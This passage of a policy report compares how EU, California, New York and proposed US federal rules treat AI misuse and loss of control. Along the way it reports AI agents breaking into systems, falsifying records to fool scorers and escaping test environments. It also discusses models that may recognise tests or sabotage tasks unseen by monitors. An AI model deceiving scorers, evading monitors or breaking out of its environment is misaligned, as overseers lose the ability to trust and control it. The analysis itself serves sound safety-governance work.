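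The centre has also released a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Researchers use uplift studies to find out whether AI would help a novice make a weapon, but the centre's Applied Systems team also uses them to measure productivity at work. The draft is therefore only partly work on misuse.

NIST's description of the centre gives no budget or staff count, so its spending can't be compared with AISI's £66 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls the centre "tiny", and none of its six teams was hiring at the end of September 2026. In a centre that small, adding a few alignment researchers could noticeably change its priorities.

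### White House control of the centre

The centre's independence has also become a concern. In November 2026 ABC News reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that staff were reporting to the White House.

The administration had planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

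Closer ties to the White House might give the centre's findings more influence. They might also lead it to focus more on cyberattacks, since one of its new managers is responsible for cybersecurity. A finding that an American company's best model was badly misaligned could be awkward for an administration that wants the country to lead in AI, and officials who report to the White House may be less willing to publish it.

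The centre still publishes some guidance, and it is taking comments on the uplift guide until 22 February 2027. But guides to good practice do not replace published test results, which show outsiders what the centre looks for and what it finds.

Congress could establish the centre in law. Bill text from the House Science Committee (2026), dated 22 June, would require the Commerce Department to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. A commerce secretary would then find it harder to rename or reshape the centre, but how much it worked on misalignment would still depend on the duties and money Congress gave it.

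## What the laws and company safety frameworks require

AISI depends on the goodwill of AI companies, but lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to impose legal duties on the largest developers. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). This section compares the EU's rules with those of California and New York.

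The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, from July 2025, gives the details of the EU's rules. Its chapter on safety and security, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), applies only to the most advanced models. The code is voluntary, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) explains, but a company that follows it can fairly easily show that it is obeying the EU's AI Act.

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in September 2025. New York then amended its own law, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, to match California's more closely. New York will not enforce the RAISE Act until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

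### How the three texts define the risks

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the EU code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and lists misalignment among its possible causes.

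The two state laws define a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

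The table covers the duties of large developers, which in the two states means those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | EU code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Enabling attacks with weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Same as California |
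| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, or evading control | Same as California |
| What to assess | All four risks, until each is acceptable | Whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, including when used inside the company | Same as California |
| What to publish | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce a risk | A safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model | Same as California |
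| What to report to government | A report on each model before release, and serious incidents | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | The same, but incidents within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

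The EU requires incident reports within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP. Both states require a report within 24 hours if an incident puts lives in imminent danger.

The fines differ greatly in size. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, $1 million is about eight minutes' revenue, while 3% of a year's turnover is about $2 billion. California's maximum was $10 million until late amendments reduced it, according to the California State Assembly.

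### What the definitions leave out

The state definitions of catastrophic risk are weak on the most common kind of misuse. Their part on cyberattacks covers only conduct "with no meaningful human oversight", which excludes a criminal who uses a model to plan an attack and supervises each step. The espionage operations described earlier might not have counted even if they had caused $1 billion in damage. The EU code doesn't have this gap, because it covers anything that makes large attacks much easier for malicious people.

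The rules on reporting incidents also seem to lean towards misalignment. New York requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get round controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers have to report misuse only if it has caused catastrophic harm, or if someone steals or tampers with a model's weights and this leads to death or injury. If a company caught a user halfway through building a biological weapon and banned the account, New York's law would not require it to tell anyone.

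But an AI system could misbehave badly without triggering a report. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody and probably caused far less than $1 billion in damage. They did falsify some records, but nearly always to fool an automatic scorer, so lawyers could argue about whether they had deceived OpenAI in the sense the law requires. California's late amendments narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, which makes it harder for officials to learn of early warnings about misuse or misalignment.

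Large developers in New York must also manage the risks of using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets round oversight. This duty mainly concerns misalignment, because internal use involves no outside customers. Developers must send the state a summary of their assessments, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential. New York will not publish its first report on incidents until 2028, and the report will be anonymised, so outsiders will learn little from it about how any one company divides its effort.

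### Biological misuse under the EU code

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model in Europe under the code. (The model's test results in this example are invented.) The developer has to identify the model's risks, measure them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it has to add protections and measure again.

For biological misuse, the developer first sets risk tiers. The code requires the tiers to be measurable and at least one of them to be above the model's current level. The developer borrows two tiers from OpenAI's framework. A model reaches the lower tier if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat, and the higher tier if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

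It then recruits 60 people with basic scientific training and gives them a harmless laboratory planning task that resembles part of making a weapon. Thirty of them can use only the internet, and three succeed. The other 30 can also use the model, with its safeguards switched off, and 12 succeed. If the model made no difference, a gap this large would appear less than 2% of the time, so the developer concludes that the model has reached the lower tier.

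The developer adds classifiers, vets users who need the blocked help, and repeats the trial with new volunteers. This time four of the 30 people with the model succeed, about as many as with the internet alone. The developer also hires experts to attack the safeguards, and they take 20 hours to find a universal jailbreak. It includes all of this in its report to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models.

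An official reading the report could still object, because a harmless task may be easier or harder than the real one, and nobody has established how much extra help to novices is too much or how many hours a safeguard should last. But the developer used methods that several companies already use. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) mentions trials with novices at Anthropic, along with tests of whether a model could automate part of acquiring a pathogen. The official could compare the new results with earlier ones and ask for a larger trial.

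### Loss of control under the EU code

The same developer must also show that the risk of losing control of its model is acceptable. It could borrow a tier from Google DeepMind. Under that tier, a model is dangerous once it understands its own situation and can act so stealthily that the company can't rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control.

Low scores on tests of stealth and self-copying would be good evidence that a model can't use these abilities against people, as long as it wasn't failing on purpose. If the model scores high, as more models probably will, the developer has to show that it wouldn't use them that way. The code requires companies to consider a model's propensities (what it tends to do) as well as its capabilities, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

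The developer puts the model through 1,000 simulated office tasks with chances to steal data or disable monitoring, and the model does nothing harmful. If the true rate of harmful behaviour were 0.3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of this result (0.997 to the power of 1,000). The test therefore can't confidently rule out a rate just under 0.3%, which would mean almost 3,000 harmful actions in a million real tasks.

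A rarer problem would be even easier to miss. Anthropic's first search of its records found break-ins in about one in 23,500 test runs. At that rate, about 96% of sets of 1,000 runs would contain none.

The developer could run far more simulations, but this helps only if the model behaves the same way in a simulation as in real use. A model that recognised the test might behave well for that reason alone. No accepted method corrects for this, and no accepted test detects hidden aims.

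The developer can also argue that its controls would limit the damage if the model were misaligned. For example, it might instruct a copy of the model to sabotage 100 tasks and find that its monitors catch 95 of the attempts. This is useful evidence about the monitors, but a model told to sabotage tasks may not try as cleverly as one with its own reasons. There is also no agreed pass mark, so the developer can't tell whether 95 is enough.

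So the code requires both risks to be acceptable, but for loss of control the developer can offer only a much weaker argument that this is the case. The AI Office then has to accept that argument or try to stop the release. If it consistently tried to stop releases, it might have to block all the most capable models, which seems politically unlikely. It is more likely to accept a reasonable effort, at least until better tests exist.

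### The AI Office's research contracts

The AI Office has been paying for some of these tests itself. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety, in six contracts. Four cover the risks in the code: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The fifth is for wider risks to society, and the sixth is for software to test AI agents.

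Two of the six contracts are clearly about misuse and one is about loss of control. Manipulation could count as either, though the code defines it mostly as something that models enable people to do. If the money were divided equally, the loss-of-control contract would get about €1.5 million and the two misuse contracts about €3 million together, but the contracts may not be equal because they cover different work.

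Even an equal division might not be best. Biological tests already exist and companies pay for many of them, so another €1.5 million would probably add more to the much thinner evidence on loss of control. But researchers may not yet know how to build a good test for hidden aims, in which case the contract would pay for better descriptions of the problem.

The whole €9 million is also tiny compared with what companies spend. Under the rough assumptions used earlier for Anthropic, it would pay for about two weeks of the company's misuse classifiers.

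### Which companies set which thresholds

California and New York require companies to publish their safety frameworks but let them decide most of the content. METR's comparison of company frameworks, last updated in December 2025, covers 12 companies, nine of which set capability thresholds.

| Company | Biological or chemical misuse | Cyber misuse | Ability to automate AI research | Misalignment or loss of control |
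|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Under investigation | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Research topics, without thresholds |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two levels, described as illustrative |
| Magic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Self-replication only |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
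| xAI | Yes | No | No | Yes, based on an honesty test |

The other three companies, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, set no capability thresholds, although Naver's framework discusses loss of control. Some of the nine, including Meta, have since changed their frameworks.

All nine companies have a threshold for biological or chemical misuse, and seven have one for cyberattacks. Only Google DeepMind and xAI have thresholds aimed directly at misalignment, though Magic's threshold for self-replication could also count. Six companies have thresholds for automating AI research, which are harder to classify. They matter for loss of control, as described earlier, but Google DeepMind defines automated research as a misuse risk, and Amazon is partly concerned that it could produce better weapons.

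Most of the misuse thresholds describe a type of person and what the model would help them do. Anthropic's threshold for its AI Safety Level 3 protections, for example, requires that the model could "significantly help" people with basic training. That wording leaves room for argument because someone has to decide how much help is significant.

Some of the cyber thresholds are more exact. One of Magic's thresholds applies if a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing power, would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Meta's covers the automatic discovery and exploitation of flaws in popular software that would take a team of experts a month or more to find. Testers can't run Magic's scenario for real, but they would know roughly what to simulate.

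Google DeepMind's misalignment levels are much vaguer. A model reaches the first level when the company "cannot rule out" that, without extra protections, the model could significantly undermine human control. It reaches the second when the company can't rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs. This seems a sensible way to describe the danger, but whether a model reaches a level depends on how much evidence the company's own staff need before they rule the danger out.

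xAI's threshold for loss of control has the opposite fault. It will release a model only if the model is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The number is exact, but a model could lie in 49% of the tests and pass. Honesty on this test is also only loosely related to whether people could shut the model down. For comparison, xAI requires a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

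OpenAI lists several misalignment problems as areas for research, including models deliberately doing badly on tests, resisting shutdown and sabotaging safeguards. It sets no thresholds for them, partly because it thinks some need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously. As a result, a model could become very good at sabotage without OpenAI automatically having to add new protections under these categories.

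### Whether regulation favours misuse work

The requirements in the three texts mostly contradict the claim, often made by critics of the current division of effort, that regulation pulls companies towards work on misuse. All three now cover loss of control, although Delaney and colleagues expected in 2024 that rules against power-seeking AI would be hard to write. The two state laws arguably demand more on misalignment than on misuse, because they leave out cyberattacks carried out under human supervision and require companies to report deceptive models.

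The EU code gives slightly more weight to misuse. Three of its four compulsory risks mostly concern what a model enables people to do. It also requires companies to define their risk tiers by capabilities, while propensities are optional. Capability tiers work well for misuse, since a company can assume that some people will want to do harm. They work less well for a model that is capable enough to escape control, because the risk then depends on what the model tends to do.

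The claim is much more convincing as an argument about what companies can prove to regulators. A company that spends $10 million on biological safeguards can show a regulator fewer successful attacks and a better result in a trial with novices. If it spent the same amount on finding hidden aims in its models, it might learn a great deal without producing evidence an official would accept, so a manager who mainly wants approval would choose the safeguards.

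New York's penalties add to this incentive. The state can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, so a precise promise is riskier than a vague one. Suppose a company promises not to release a model that helps more than 15% of novices finish a certain task, and also promises to keep the risk of losing control "appropriately low". The state can check the first promise but would find it very hard to prove that the company broke the second. The company then has a legal reason to work on keeping the first promise and to avoid making the second more precise.

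These fines are too small to influence a large company much on their own. But a company publicly found to have broken its own safety rules could lose customers and government contracts, and the EU's fines are large enough to influence companies directly. Commercial pressure also pushes companies towards misuse work, as described earlier, so it would be hard to tell how much of a company's safeguards budget is due to the law.

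Regulation could also push companies toward misalignment work. If the AI Office rejected weak evidence on loss of control, companies would have to pay for research into better tests. They would probably move money from misuse work, where their evidence was already good enough. The code's effect therefore depends more on how strictly officials apply it than on its wording.

The claim that regulation has already shifted staff towards misuse is plausible but unproven. A good way to test it would be to see whether companies hired more people for safeguards or for alignment after the laws took effect, but companies don't publish those numbers.

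### The federal bills of December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals on frontier AI that members of the US Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

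| Proposal | Main sponsor or sponsors | Who would test models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Government approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, before internal use as well as release |

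The FRONTIER Act has changed a lot since July, when its original backers included Trahan and two Republicans. That version would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Of the three current proposals, only the SAFE AI Act has a formal Republican sponsor, Maloy.

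The MONITOR Act's approval system would make evidence of safety especially important. If the regulator approved models mainly on the evidence companies could supply, developers would have a strong reason to spend on misuse tests. Approval of the most capable models might take a long time if the regulator insisted on good evidence about loss of control.

The SAFE AI Act addresses misalignment more than the other two. Rep. Sara Jacobs justified it partly by citing models that had broken out of their test environments (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Testing models before internal use would help cover the period when a misaligned model may have the most access to a company's systems. The draft would also let CAISI, the American testing centre, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities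 grow and to keep a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research.

The centre has no team working mainly on misalignment, so it would need new staff to decide what rate of growth is too fast, or how much oversight is meaningful. Officials could at least enforce a limit on growth without proving that a particular model was misaligned, though they would still need a good measure of capability.

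### Liability for what a model does

The SAFE AI Act draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This could do more than any testing rule to correct the bias towards safety measures whose value is easy to prove. Testing rules require a company to show in advance that its model is safe. If the company is liable for harm the model does, it gains from any measure that works, even one whose value it can't demonstrate to a regulator.

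Suppose a developer's AI agents run a million tasks a year, one task in 23,500 leads to a break-in at another company, and each break-in costs the victim $2 million. (The rate comes from Anthropic's tests, and the other numbers are invented.) The developer would face about 43 break-ins and $85 million in claims a year. An alignment project that halved the rate would save it roughly $43 million a year, so the project would be worth paying for even if nobody could explain exactly how it worked.

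The rule's scope depends on whose intention counts. If an action is unintended only when neither the developer nor the user wanted it, the rule covers misalignment but not misuse. If only the developer's intention matters, it also covers an attack that a criminal tricks a model into carrying out. The developer would then have a new reason to spend on jailbreak defences, and the rule would do less to shift effort towards alignment.

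Liability also works badly for the worst outcomes. A company can't pay more than it owns, and a court can't order compensation if the harm prevents courts from working. It may be hard to trace an attack to a particular model, especially an open-weight one that someone else has modified. The rule would therefore be most useful against small and medium-sized harms, though preventing those might teach companies something about the larger ones.

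Two other bills would add narrower duties. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Loss of control is the more obvious reason for such a switch, but the switch could also stop criminals from using a model on the developer's computers. A company could easily show that a switch works on a model that doesn't resist, but that would be only weak evidence that it would work on one that does.

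None of the three major proposals is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after passage, but until the rest of the act took effect, the federal government would have few of the new tests it needed to determine whether a model was dangerous.
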